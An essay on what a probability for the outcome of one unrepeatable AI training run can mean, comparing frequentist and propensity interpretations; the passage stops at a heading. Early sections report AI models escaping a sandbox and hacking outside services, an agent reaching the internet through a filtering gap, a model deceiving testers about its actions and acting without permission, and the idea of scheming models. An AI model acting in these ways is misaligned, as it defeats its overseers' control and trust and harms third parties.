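# The meaning and justification of probabilities for the outcome of a single, unrepeatable AI training run

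## Training runs, dangerous outcomes and two kinds of probability

A single-case probability is the probability of one particular event, rather than of a series of similar events. Examples include the probability that it will rain in one town tomorrow and the probability that a company's next large AI model will turn out to be dangerous. Philosophers and statisticians have argued for more than a century about what, if anything, could make such a number correct, since the event happens at most once and there is no frequency to compare the number with. Much depends on what the single case consists of, so it helps to start with the training run.

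### What happens in a training run

A training run is one execution of the procedure that turns data, code and starting weights into a finished model. The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output for a given input, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Few developers publish the details of their training runs, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the making of six language models, the largest with about 375 billion weights.

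Training software draws the starting weights and shuffles the data using a pseudorandom generator, a small program that computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers from one number, the random seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In the experiments of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the starting weights and the shuffling were the only sources of randomness, and each had its own seed. Here, s stands for all the seeds of a run together.

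Then comes pre-training. The network receives a batch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A quantity called the loss measures how badly these predictions fit the real text. The software computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. In its simplest form the update is

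w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t),

where w(t) stands for the weights after t steps, g(t) for the gradient on the current batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The largest K2 model went through 450,000 such steps on about 33.5 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in all, and then through another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks in an environment such as a search engine or a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), a program scores the results, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its model this way, merged their weights into one model, and finished with a round of training on demonstrations.

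People intervene during the run. After 210,000 steps the team changed the mixture of data. The run went back to an older checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, forty times during pre-training, usually because the loss had suddenly jumped. *K2-Horizon* describes one such jump near step 199,555, where the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. When the run resumed from step 199,500, the loss jumped again at nearly the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far. A deeper rollback, to step 196,000, fixed this, but new jumps followed a little later, and the run resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 let it continue. The team deliberately left the monitoring program without a rule against such loops, so that an engineer would notice and decide how far to go back.

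A run's configuration, c, is everything about it that somebody chooses rather than draws at random: data, architecture, reward, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and staff decisions. The result of a run is then a function T(s, c), which takes a seed s and a configuration c and returns a finished model and a record of the run. T is deterministic if the computers reproduce the arithmetic exactly. Often they do not, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports same-seed runs that drifted apart. But this seems to be a limit only of ordinary practice. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training software, built by the company DeepSeek, that is deterministic bit for bit, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem".

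Staff decisions and live outside data both complicate this notation. Engineers respond to what the run does. With another seed, the loss might have jumped at a different step, and a rollback to step 196,000 would have been pointless. Holding c fixed while s varies must therefore mean holding fixed the rule by which engineers respond to what they see, not the decisions they actually took. Where they use their judgment, nobody has written that rule down. If a model consults a live search engine during training, the answers depend on the day and on other people, which neither s nor c includes. A stored copy of the web removes this problem because it counts as data. T(s, c) is therefore exact for a sealed, fully automated run and an idealisation for a run with people in it.

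### Why nobody repeats a frontier run

If T is deterministic, running the same seed and configuration twice produces the same model, so the repetition reveals nothing about how often such runs go wrong. An informative repetition would keep c and change s, but the compute required makes this difficult even for models of modest size. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens for its experiments on models with 3 billion weights. That was too much to repeat in every setting, so the researchers tried extra seeds only on the configuration that mattered most to their conclusions. A single pre-training run of the largest K2 model, a far larger network, used about fourteen times as many tokens.

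By the time a developer could afford a second run, it would have better data and a staff who had learned from the first, so it would be unlikely to choose the same c. Some harms also rule out a second attempt. In July 2026, AI models from OpenAI broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Deleting a model does not undo such an intrusion, and a responsible developer would not run the same configuration another hundred times to measure how often that happens.

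### What counts as a dangerous outcome

"The run goes badly" is too vague to have a probability. Let D, the dangerous outcome, be either a harmful event during the run or a finished model with a specified dangerous disposition.

Whether an incident counts as D depends on how D is worded, as an event at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows. An AI agent in a training run had to identify a person from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried to query other search engines with code, and it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the company's network filtering. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Training resumed on 1 October after a security overhaul, according to The Straits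 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The incident therefore counts as D if D means "any escape from the sandbox", but probably not if D means "serious damage to a third party".

Soon afterwards OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems with the model itself. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. These are dispositions, meaning facts about what a model would do in certain kinds of circumstances. A model has them even if those circumstances never arise.

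An event can occur during training even if the finished model lacks the corresponding disposition. In the September run, the reward signal already penalised the behaviour, so further training might have removed the tendency, though OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. Events also depend on the safeguards around the model. A better filter would have prevented the September incident even with the same weights, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accordingly relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when the model's alignment is less certain.

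Many safety researchers worry most about the reverse case, a dangerous disposition with no event to reveal it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a "schemer" if it behaves well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He gives a subjective probability of about 25% that a model will be doing this, given that it is coherently goal-directed and somewhat better than human level, that it understands it is a model in training, and that its developers made it with standard pre-training and then reinforcement learning from human feedback on diverse, long-horizon, real-world tasks. He offers many arguments about the wide range of goals that would motivate scheming, but he did not calculate the figure from them; he writes that he is "just pulling a number from my gut". The conditions also describe a kind of run rather than a particular run, so anybody who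 wants a probability for the run that starts next Monday has to decide whether it is of that kind, and whether anything else about it should change the number.

### What the axioms settle

About the mathematics there is little dispute. The statistician Philip Dawid surveys the rival conceptions of probability, and Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, notes that all the main factions largely accept the axioms of Andrey Kolmogorov, who published them in 1933. They define a probability space, which has three parts. Ω is the set of possible outcomes. F is a collection of subsets of Ω, the events that are to have probabilities; it includes Ω itself, the complement of every event in it, and the union of any two. P is a function that gives each event a number, subject to these rules:

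1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
2. P(Ω) = 1.
3. P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B have no outcome in common.

Kolmogorov also extended the third rule to infinite sequences of events. A function that assigns weights additively in this way is a measure, and P is a probability measure because its total weight is 1.

The rules exclude some opinions. Someone breaks them by giving D a probability of 5% and not-D a probability of 90%, or by counting every schemer as dangerous while thinking a schemer more probable than a dangerous model. But the rules only constrain the numbers relative to one another. In the smallest space where the question can arise, the only outcomes are D and not-D, and we can set P(D) = p and P(not-D) = 1 − p for any p from 0 to 1. Neither number is negative and they add up to 1, so all three rules hold whether p is 5% or 95%.

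Describing the possibilities more finely does not determine P(D) either. Let Ω be the set of all seeds that the software accepts, hold c fixed, and suppose that T(s, c) is a dangerous model for one seed in twenty. If every seed has equal weight, P(D) is 0.05. If each dangerous seed has twice the weight of a harmless one, P(D) is 0.10/1.05, or about 0.095. If the one seed that the staff will use has all the weight, P(D) is either 0 or 1. All three measures satisfy the axioms, and T is the same in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the examples of length, mass and volume, which also satisfy the axioms when scaled to a total of 1, although nobody takes them for probabilities. Something besides the mathematics must determine which measure is right, if any is.

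### Chance and credence

A chance is a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes. The usual example is a radium atom, which has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Two engineers with different information may have different credences about the same training run without either being mistaken, but if they give different values for its chance, at least one is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists a third concept, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. Here it serves as a standard for judging credences, since a person may believe something more strongly than the evidence warrants.

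The philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule to connect chance and credence, which he named the Principal Principle. Someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no inadmissible evidence, should have a credence equal to that chance. With Cr for a reasonable person's credence before any evidence comes in and ch for chance,

Cr(A | ch(A) = x and E) = x,

where E is any admissible evidence and the vertical bar means "given that". Evidence is inadmissible, roughly, if it bears on the outcome by some route other than the chance. Suppose that the chance of D really is 5%, and that one employee has secretly executed the very same seed and configuration on a second cluster, with exact arithmetic, and examined the finished model. That employee should not stay at 5%. It is less clear what to say about a person who merely knows s and c, from which the outcome follows but who cannot do the computation.

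Under the principle, a person who does not know the chance should average the values it might have, weighted by her confidence in each. Suppose Ana is 80% confident that the chance of D is 1% and 20% confident that it is 21%. Her credence in D should be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.05. Ben is certain that the chance is 5%. Carla believes that the outcome is already fixed, so that the chance is 0 or 1, and she is 5% confident that it is 1. All three would answer "5%" in a survey, but Ben's uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that it comes from randomness in the process, while Carla's is epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing which process she faces. Ana has some of each. A study that established the chance would change Ana's credence and could tell Carla whether D will happen, but Ben would expect to learn nothing from it.

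### One sentence, four readings

Read as a frequency, the sentence "this run has a 5% probability of producing a dangerous model" means that one in twenty runs of some kind produces a dangerous model. The runs of that kind are the reference class, and a single run belongs to many reference classes, such as the runs of one company or the runs that use a certain type of reward. Dawid calls conceptions of this sort "groupist" and contrasts them with "individualist" ones. On the propensity reading, which is individualist, the sentence is about this run alone. It means that the set-up of hardware, code and data has a physical tendency of strength 0.05 to produce a dangerous model, much as a loaded die has a tendency to land on six.

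The sentence can also express a weight on initial conditions. T is then a fixed, deterministic function, and the claim is that the starting points from which it leads to a dangerous model carry 5% of the total weight. The obvious starting points are seeds, but the choice of a seed has causes too, so one could instead use the physical state of the world before anybody typed the seed in. Finally, the sentence can express a degree of belief. It then describes the speaker, who would regard odds of 19 to 1 against a dangerous model as fair.

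The sentence can be true on one of these readings and false on another. Suppose that under c one seed in twenty leads to a dangerous model, that none of the developer's forty earlier runs produced one, and that an engineer who has seen some alarming test results is 30% confident that this run will. The sentence is then true if the probability comes from weighting the seeds equally, but false if it is the frequency among the developer's earlier runs or the engineer's degree of belief.

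It also matters whether the question is asked before or after the run. Dawid's examples include Barack Obama's remark, after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, that it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there. Bin Laden was either there or not, so the natural reading is that Obama was describing his advisers' uncertainty or his own. A developer who asks about a finished model is in the same position, because the weights already exist and either have the disposition or lack it. An objective chance seems more plausible before the run, but if T is deterministic and the staff have already fixed both s and c, it is not obvious what difference starting the run makes.

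The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1966 that an interpretation of probability should make the axioms true, allow people to find out the values at least in principle, and explain why probability is a guide to life. For a single training run, his criteria suggest three questions to put to every account:

1. What are the possible outcomes?
2. What supplies their weights?
3. Why should the weight guide expectations about this run?

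## Probability as frequency across repeated runs

Frequentists define the probability of an event as the share of cases of some kind in which it happens. This makes probability objective, since anybody can count cases, and it fits coin tosses and life insurance well. The view has two main versions, one based on actual cases and the other on the cases there would be if the series went on forever.

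### Counting actual runs

According to finite frequentism, the probability of an attribute in a finite reference class is the share of the actual members of the class that have it. If the class B contains n training runs, and k of them have a dangerous outcome, then

P(D in B) = k/n.

If B contains only the run in question, then n is 1 and k is 0 or 1, so the probability is 0 or 1, and anyone who says "5%" before the run is certain to be wrong. A second run adds only one more possible value, 1/2. With thirty runs, the nearest available values to 5% are 1/30 and 2/30, about 3.3% and 6.7%. No finite class can give an irrational probability.

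In a larger class, luck can affect how often an outcome occurs. Suppose each of a developer's forty runs independently had a 5% chance of a dangerous outcome. The probability that all forty turn out harmless is then 0.95^40, or about 13%, so an engineer who has seen forty harmless runs should wonder whether the developer was lucky. Finite frequentism leaves no room for that possibility, because it defines the probability as the frequency in the class, which is 0 out of 40. Adding future runs to the class doesn't help much, because the probability for next Monday's run would then depend on what other people do next year, which seems irrelevant to it.

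Alan Hájek's *"Mises redux" — Redux* (1996) collects fifteen arguments against finite frequentism. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, quotes Hájek's verdict that the view is "good methodology, bad analysis". Forty harmless runs are good evidence that the probability of D is low, but that probability is not the same thing as the frequency of D in those runs.

### Letting the series go on for ever

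Hypothetical frequentism replaces the actual share of dangerous outcomes with the limit that share would approach if the reference class were infinite. Let f(n) be the share among the first n runs of this infinite class. The probability of D is p if, for every margin ε greater than 0, there is some number N such that f(n) stays within ε of p for all n greater than N. On this definition, p can be any number from 0 to 1, and forty lucky runs at the start don't change it, because their effect on f(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows.

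The mathematician Richard von Mises gave this idea its best-known form in 1928. He defined probability only for a collective, an infinite sequence of outcomes that meets two conditions. The relative frequency of each attribute must approach a limit, and this limit must be the same in every subsequence picked out by an admissible rule. Roughly, an admissible rule is one a gambler could use, so it must not depend on the outcome of the case it selects. A sequence that alternates heads, tails, heads, tails has a limiting frequency of 1/2 for heads, but it is not a collective, because a gambler could bet on heads at every odd-numbered toss and always win. Similarly, if every second training run were dangerous, a developer who knew the pattern would not treat the next run as a 50% risk.

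It proved hard to say which rules are admissible. Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that collectives exist as long as the rules can be listed one by one. But Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, for any such list, a gambler can exploit some of the sequences that count as collectives. In one such sequence, the frequency of heads approaches 1/2 but, after some point, always from above, so someone who keeps betting on heads is sure to be ahead eventually. Steeger concludes that frequentists should stop trying to define randomness and require only that frequencies have a limit.

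### What it would mean to repeat a training run endlessly

In 2009 Hájek published fifteen more arguments, this time against hypothetical frequentism. Some are technical, but several apply directly to training runs.

If every run in an endless series uses the same seed s and configuration c, every run produces the same model, and the limiting frequency of D is 0 or 1. If c stays fixed and s varies, the series must eventually reuse seeds, because a 64-bit seed has only about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values. The limit then depends on how often each seed comes up. If the series repeatedly cycles through all the seeds, the limit is the share of seeds that lead to D. If the staff favour certain seeds, the limit may be different. Endless repetition alone gives no reason to prefer the first series to the second.

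Real developers would not keep c fixed anyway, because they learn. Hájek gives the example of someone who repeatedly throws darts at a bull's-eye. She improves with practice, or becomes overconfident after a string of hits, so the long-run frequency of hits is not the probability that her next throw will hit. The natural response is to imagine a series in which her skill stays frozen at today's level. For a training run, this would mean freezing the engineers' skill, the data, the chips and whatever parts of the outside world the model can reach. Hájek objects that the thrower's frozen state then determines the probability, and the frequencies become an "idle wheel".

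He also finds the infinite series itself bizarre. An endless series of decaying radium atoms would need more matter than the universe contains, and an endless series of frontier runs would need an infinite supply of chips and electricity. This objection seems weaker because, as Steeger points out, physicists derive the behaviour of ordinary gases by letting the number of particles go to infinity, and this doesn't commit them to believing that infinite gases exist.

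The limit also depends on the order of the trials, which is a more serious problem. Suppose an infinite series of runs repeats a pattern of one dangerous run followed by nineteen harmless ones. The limiting frequency of dangerous runs is 1/20. Rearranging the same runs so that dangerous and harmless ones alternate changes the limit to 1/2. No run is left out, because there are infinitely many of each kind. Other arrangements give any other limit from 0 to 1. Reordering twenty actual runs, by contrast, would not change the frequency. Order in time does not always settle which arrangement to use, because hypothetical runs with different seeds could all take place at once in different data centres.

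The share of dangerous runs may have no limit. Suppose one dangerous run is followed by one harmless run, then two dangerous runs by two harmless ones, then four by four, with the numbers doubling each time. The share never settles, because it is exactly 1/2 after each group of harmless runs and close to 2/3 after each of the later groups of dangerous ones. Something like this could happen if the industry went through longer and longer phases of trouble and repair.

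Hájek's deepest objection is that there is no fact about what the series would look like. He imagines a coin that somebody tosses only once, and it lands heads. If the coin is chancy, "heads" and "tails" are equally good answers to how it would have landed on a second toss, and neither is true. If there is no fact about the second toss, there is none about infinitely many of them. Mario Hubert replies in *Reviving Frequentism* (2020) that where the physics is deterministic, the initial conditions settle how the second toss would have gone.

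His reply works better for a sealed, automated training run than for a coin. T(s, c) has a definite value for every seed even if nobody computes it, just as two large numbers have a definite product even if nobody has multiplied them. So "with seed 7 this configuration would have produced a dangerous model" is either true or false. But the question "what would a second run have produced?" doesn't specify a seed, so Hájek can ask which one the staff would have drawn. If engineers step in during the run, he can also ask what they would have decided.

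### From the class to the single run

Von Mises accepted that his theory gives no probability to a single case. His example in *Probability, Statistics and Truth* is life insurance. He held that the probability of dying within the year belongs to a large class of insured people of the same age, and that applying it to one of them is meaningless.

For von Mises, "this run has a 5% probability of producing a dangerous model" can only be a misleading way of talking about a series of runs. The mathematics of limits supports this view. If the outcome of one run in an endless series is changed from harmless to dangerous, f(n), the share of dangerous outcomes in the first n runs, rises by at most 1/n. This difference shrinks to zero as n grows, so the limit doesn't change. Even if the first million runs were all dangerous, the limit could still be 5%. A limiting frequency is therefore compatible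 with any outcome of this run and of every other run that people will ever carry out.

People still have to decide whether to go ahead with particular runs, and Hans Reichenbach, also a frequentist, tried to provide a basis for decisions about single cases. He agreed that, strictly speaking, only a class has a probability, but he allowed a person to transfer the class's frequency to a single case as the basis for a bet, which he called a posit. The justification is that this policy succeeds in the long run. If 5% of the runs in a class are dangerous, somebody who posits "harmless" every time will be right 95% of the time. The bets need not all be about training runs, since a company also bets on suppliers, lawsuits and product launches. However, the policy works only over a long series of bets, and if one dangerous outcome would end the company, the developer may not survive to make the rest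 of them.

Reichenbach also needed to say which class to take the frequency from, and he advised using the narrowest one for which there are reliable statistics. The invented figures in the following table show how far this advice helps. In the example, a laboratory is about to train a language model at a larger scale than anyone has tried, and its run belongs to all three classes in the table.

| Reference class | Earlier runs | Dangerous outcomes | Frequency |
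|---|---|---|---|
| All language-model runs | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Runs of this laboratory | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Runs at a new scale, by any laboratory | 10 | 3 | 30% |

Reichenbach's rule excludes the 1%, because the first class contains both of the others. It does not decide between 4% and 30%, since neither of those two classes contains the other. Suppose that two runs belong to both. They may be the laboratory's two dangerous runs, which would make the frequency in the overlap 100%, but the figures in the table are also consistent with only one or neither of them having been dangerous. Even if the laboratory's records show that both were harmless, two cases are too few for reliable statistics. Reichenbach held that in such a situation one should draw no inference and collect more information about the overlap. Here that means carrying out more runs of the kind that the laboratory is unsure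 whether to risk.

Describing the run in more detail does not solve the problem, because each detail shrinks the class. Once the description includes the seed and the full configuration, the class contains only that run, and the frequency is 0 or 1 again. Another option is to use a class so uniform that dividing it further would not change the frequency. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* points out that nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data and computation, because the requirement applies to every possible way of dividing the data. According to the paper, statistical methods can reduce the problem for people who make a great many individual predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for any one individual. Frontier runs are too rare for these methods to help much.

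Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, have criticized forecasts of AI catastrophe for lacking a good reference class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations face the same problem as frequentism. A propensity theorist, for instance, must decide which features of the training run belong to the set-up that has the tendency to produce the outcome. Hájek concedes that some versions of these theories escape the problem, but thinks they do so by giving up any explanation of why probability should guide our expectations.

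Hájek distinguishes two problems. The first is which of the three numbers is the run's real probability. He answers that none of them is, because a probability is always relative to a condition. P(D | this laboratory) = 4% and P(D | new scale) = 30% can both be true, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. The second problem is which of these conditional probabilities someone should use to decide what to do. He admits that this problem remains, and it is the one the laboratory needs to solve.

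### Recent defences of frequentism

Steeger thinks that Hájek's arguments refute only those who treat the infinite series as a real or imaginary object. He borrows the philosopher John Norton's distinction between positing an infinite object and using a limit to describe finite things approximately. A sphere of radius r has a surface-to-volume ratio of 3/r, which tends to 0 as r grows. The limit, 0, approximately describes very large spheres, even though there is no infinite sphere. Steeger holds that a probability likewise describes an actual frequency in a finite class, to within a stated tolerance ε. For coin tosses and a tolerance of 0.05, 1/2 is accurate enough. Persi Diaconis and colleagues have argued that a coin lands with the same side up as it started about 51% of the time, but this matters only to someone who wants a tolerance below 0.01 and has roughly a quarter of a million tosses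 to check. The problem of ordering disappears because the class is finite.

A single run is harder for him. The actual frequency will be 0 or 1, and the value 0.05 is close to the first but 0.95 away from the second. A tolerance loose enough to cover both outcomes would also let in every value from 0.05 to 0.95. Steeger concedes that no strict tolerance works for an event that happens once. For a coin that somebody tosses once and then destroys, he falls back on a counterfactual with a finite series: had the coin undergone a large number of tosses, about half would have come up heads. The equivalent for a training run might be a thousand runs with the same configuration and different seeds. If p is 5%, the standard deviation of the observed share is

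√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.05 × 0.95/1000) ≈ 0.007,

so the share would almost certainly fall within about two percentage points of 5%. This is a much more sensible question than one about an infinite series. But the symmetry of the coin and the record of other coins give us reason to believe Steeger's counterfactual. There is no symmetry between D and not-D, and researchers who have trained many copies of a model with different seeds have mostly done so with small ones.

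Hubert keeps the infinite series but puts a physical theory underneath it. Let X(k) be 1 if the k-th repetition of a process has the outcome of interest and 0 if it does not. The outcome has probability p if the process is "in principle infinitely repeatable", its instances are uncorrelated, and for every ε greater than 0

λ( |(X(1) + … + X(N))/N − p| < ε ) → 1 as N → ∞.

λ measures the size of sets of initial conditions of the universe. The formula means that the frequency ends up near p in almost all the universes that the laws of physics allow, or, in Hubert's term, "typically". This is the law of large numbers, except that λ is used only to tell large sets from small ones. Hubert can therefore avoid the common objection that frequentism is circular because it defines probability through a theorem that already mentions it. He also shows that, in a finite series of N repetitions, the frequency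 is within ε of p for a set of initial conditions with measure greater than 1 − 1/(ε²N). With a million repetitions and ε = 0.01, this bound is 99%.

Hubert notes that a machine that tossed a coin in exactly the same way each time could give heads with a probability of 100%. Likewise, a deterministic training run with a fixed seed would give the same outcome every time it was repeated. A probability between 0% and 100% requires the starting conditions to vary. Runs with a fixed configuration and independently drawn seeds probably meet Hubert's requirement that the instances be uncorrelated, but one company's successive runs probably do not, because the company reuses code and data, and a flaw in one model may well turn up in the next. Hubert is a pluralist about probability, and would use another interpretation for a process that cannot be repeated even in principle.

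The economist Aris Spanos (2013), in *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference*, argues that the mechanism behind the data only has to be repeatable in principle. The "long run" need not be a physical series or take up any time. A statistician models this mechanism, for instance by assuming that the outcomes X(1), X(2) and so on are independent and that each equals 1 with the same probability θ. She then tests whether the data look typical of that model. If they do, θ applies to each trial, and Spanos thinks this answers the complaint that frequentists cannot assign probabilities to single events.

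A statistical model can be tested only where there are enough data. Spanos's definition of a statistical model requires fewer unknown parameters than observations, and a single training run supplies only one observation, D or not-D, for the one parameter θ. The statistician must therefore include other runs and assume that the same mechanism produced them, which is a choice of reference class. She can test that choice if she has enough runs. If the laboratory's dangerous outcomes cluster among its largest runs, a constant θ is the wrong model, and she should let θ depend on scale. But with only two dangerous outcomes in fifty runs, she would struggle to tell a cluster from a coincidence.

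In the most recent defence, *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026), Louis Vervoort aims to show that von Mises was essentially right. He drops the infinite collectives and defines probability up to a stated precision. On his account, an event has a probability only if it is repeated, or could be, in similar conditions and its frequency then stabilises. He adds that these conditions should be divided into the object, the subsystem that starts the trial, and the subsystem that probes the result. In a training run, these might be the network with its training software, the procedure for drawing seeds, and the safety tests that decide whether a finished model counts as dangerous. This division is useful because changing the tests can change the frequency of D even if the models stay the same.

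Vervoort's definition allows an outcome of a run made only once to have a probability, as long as somebody could repeat the run in similar conditions and the outcome's frequency would stabilise. He regards the stabilisation of frequencies as one of the best-confirmed facts in science. If a long series of measurements suddenly shifts, physicists look for a change in the apparatus or its surroundings rather than give up on stable frequencies. But the confirmation comes from experiments that people have repeated many times, and nobody has done this with a frontier run. Until somebody does, a probability of, say, 5% for an outcome is a conjecture about how the set-up would behave, and any support for it must come from smaller experiments or from what we know about the set-up itself.

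## Probability as a tendency of the single run

Karl Popper began as a frequentist but changed his mind in the 1950s. He wanted to make sense of statements about single atoms in quantum mechanics, such as "this radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years". He also had a simpler argument, which Eagle (2004) retells in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability*. Somebody throws a loaded die many times, which lands on six a quarter of the time, and includes one or two throws of a fair die in the sequence. The frequency of sixes in the whole sequence is very close to 1/4, so a frequentist who uses this sequence must say that the fair die had a probability of 1/4 of landing on six, although intuitively it was 1/6. The frequentist can reply that the sequence is the wrong one to use because it mixes two experiments, but that means accepting that the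 conditions behind each throw matter. Popper concluded that the probability belongs to those conditions.

He called it a propensity, a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. Propensities are dispositions, like fragility, so a set-up could have a 5% propensity to produce a dangerous model even if somebody uses it once and then dismantles it. Frequencies are evidence of the propensity. Fetzer (1974) writes in *Statistical Probabilities* that they "display but do not also define" it.

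### What has the tendency

Charles Sanders Peirce had much the same idea in 1910, but he thought the tendency belonged to the die. Popper attributed it to the whole arrangement for throwing the die, since a strong magnet under the table could change the odds. Popper's early papers leave it unclear whether the arrangement tends to produce a frequency over many throws or a single result, and his successors disagreed about which it was.

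On a long-run theory, a propensity is the tendency of a repeatable type of set-up to produce certain frequencies if the set-up is repeated many times. Donald Gillies defends this version in *Varieties of propensity*. On a single-case theory, a propensity is a tendency to produce a particular result on a particular occasion. Ronald Giere attributes this tendency to the actual set-up on that one trial, and Fetzer's theory is similar. The later Popper attributed it to "the whole physical situation", and David Miller attributes it to the state of the world at a time. For a training run, that state includes the chips and the data, but also the engineer who might stop the run and the websites that the model might reach.

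The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the number means something different on each theory. On a long-run theory, if a type of training run has a 5% propensity for dangerous models, it has a very strong tendency to produce them in about one run in twenty. The 5% is the frequency the set-up tends to produce, not the strength of the tendency. On a single-case theory, this run has a weak tendency to produce a dangerous model, and the 5% measures the strength of that tendency.

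Gillies's version is easier to test, since people can repeat the set-up and count the outcomes. But he holds that a single event has no propensity of its own, and that its probability can only be subjective. Suárez (2014), in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, finds the long-run view unstable because it appeals to the generating conditions to escape the problems of frequentism, and after that there seems to be little reason to mention sequences. Eagle adds that it is hard to see how a tendency could produce the right frequency in a thousand runs without acting in each of them. Of the propensity theories, only the single-case ones could give an objective probability for a run that happens once.

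### The argument from determinism

Suppose a training run is sealed and fully automated, and the staff have entered the seed but not started the run. There is a short argument against giving an outcome of this run a propensity of 5%.

1. If the computers reproduce the arithmetic exactly, T(s, c) fixes the finished model and the record of the run, and therefore fixes whether D happens.
2. The staff have already chosen s and c, so both are part of the physical situation.
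3. The single-case propensity for D is the strength of that situation's tendency to produce D.
4. A situation that can develop in only one way has a tendency of strength 1 to develop in that way, and no tendency to develop in any other.
5. Therefore the propensity for D is 1 if T(s, c) is dangerous, and 0 if it is harmless.

The propensity at this point is 0 or 1, even though nobody can work out which without doing the training. An engineer who gives it as 5% is certain to be wrong, just as she was under finite frequentism with a class of one.

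Many propensity theorists accept this. Giere and Hugh Mellor both hold that all propensities in a deterministic world are 0 or 1, and Giere treats the probabilities that people assign to coins and dice in classical physics as useful fictions. Some philosophers reject step 4 and argue that chances between 0 and 1 are compatible with determinism, but they usually base those chances on the laws of nature or initial conditions rather than on tendencies. A propensity theorist who wants to keep the 5% has to assume a different set-up, time or physics.

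The set-up could be described without the seed, as "configuration c with some seed or other", which leaves the outcome open. But there are many ways to describe a set-up incompletely. Suppose that 20% of seeds (type A) produce starting weights with some unusual feature, and the rest (type B) do not. Under c, 13% of type A seeds and 3% of type B seeds lead to a dangerous model, which comes to 5% of all seeds. If the staff have entered a type A seed, the run is an instance of "c with some seed" (5%), of "c with a type A seed" (13%), and of "c with this seed" (0% or 100%). All three are repeatable types of set-up, and each has its own long-run propensity to produce a dangerous model.

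This is the reference class problem again. Eagle argues that long-run theories inherit it, because every set of generating conditions defines some long run. A defender could say that omitting the seed is less arbitrary than omitting the learning rate, because the staff choose the learning rate for a reason and leave the seed to chance. That seems right, but it is a reason to look at how the seed was drawn, which happened before the situation in step 2.

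**Going back to before the draw.** Suppose that a device based on radioactive decay draws the seed at 9:01. At 9:00 the state of the world leaves s open, so step 4 does not apply. If q(s) is the device's propensity to produce seed s, the propensity for a dangerous outcome is

P(D) = the sum of q(s) over all seeds s for which T(s, c) is dangerous.

If the device favours no seed, this propensity is the share of dangerous seeds, 5% in the example. At 9:01 it jumps to 0 or 1. Miller and the later Popper can accept this without contradiction, because they attribute propensities to the situation at a particular time, and the situation has changed.

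The earlier propensity can still be useful after the jump. If an engineer knows that it was 5% but cannot compute T, she learns nothing relevant when she reads the seed off the screen. She should remain 5% confident of D, although she now knows that its chance is 0 or 1. She has moved from Ben's position to Carla's. She should make the same decision about starting the run at 9:00 and at 9:02.

However, most laboratories do not draw their seeds from radioactive sources. Someone types in 42, or a program reads the clock. The weights q(s) are then the tendencies of a person or a clock to produce each seed s, and there is no reason to expect them to be equal. If the world is deterministic, only one seed was ever possible, however far back we look.

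**Finding indeterminism in the hardware.** Step 1 fails on much ordinary hardware, where runs with the same seed can diverge. This alone doesn't produce an intermediate propensity. For example, a run may add the numbers from two chips in a different order because one chip finished sooner, and the exact temperatures and voltages in the data centre may have determined which one. The whole physical situation then determines the outcome, though s and c alone don't, and steps 2 to 5 work as before with that situation in place of s and c.

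The propensity lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if some physically undetermined event, such as a radioactive decay that flips a bit in memory, can change whether the finished model is dangerous. Popper came to believe that large-scale events are indeterministic in general, which Eagle calls ad hoc. Whether this holds for training runs is partly an empirical question. It depends on how far tiny disturbances grow and whether they affect the model's dispositions as well as its individual weights. Even if they do, the propensity view has an odd consequence. A laboratory that installed software as exact as DeepSeek's, and hardware that corrected every flipped bit, would change the propensity from 5% to 0 or 1 without making its models any safer.

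### Humphreys's paradox

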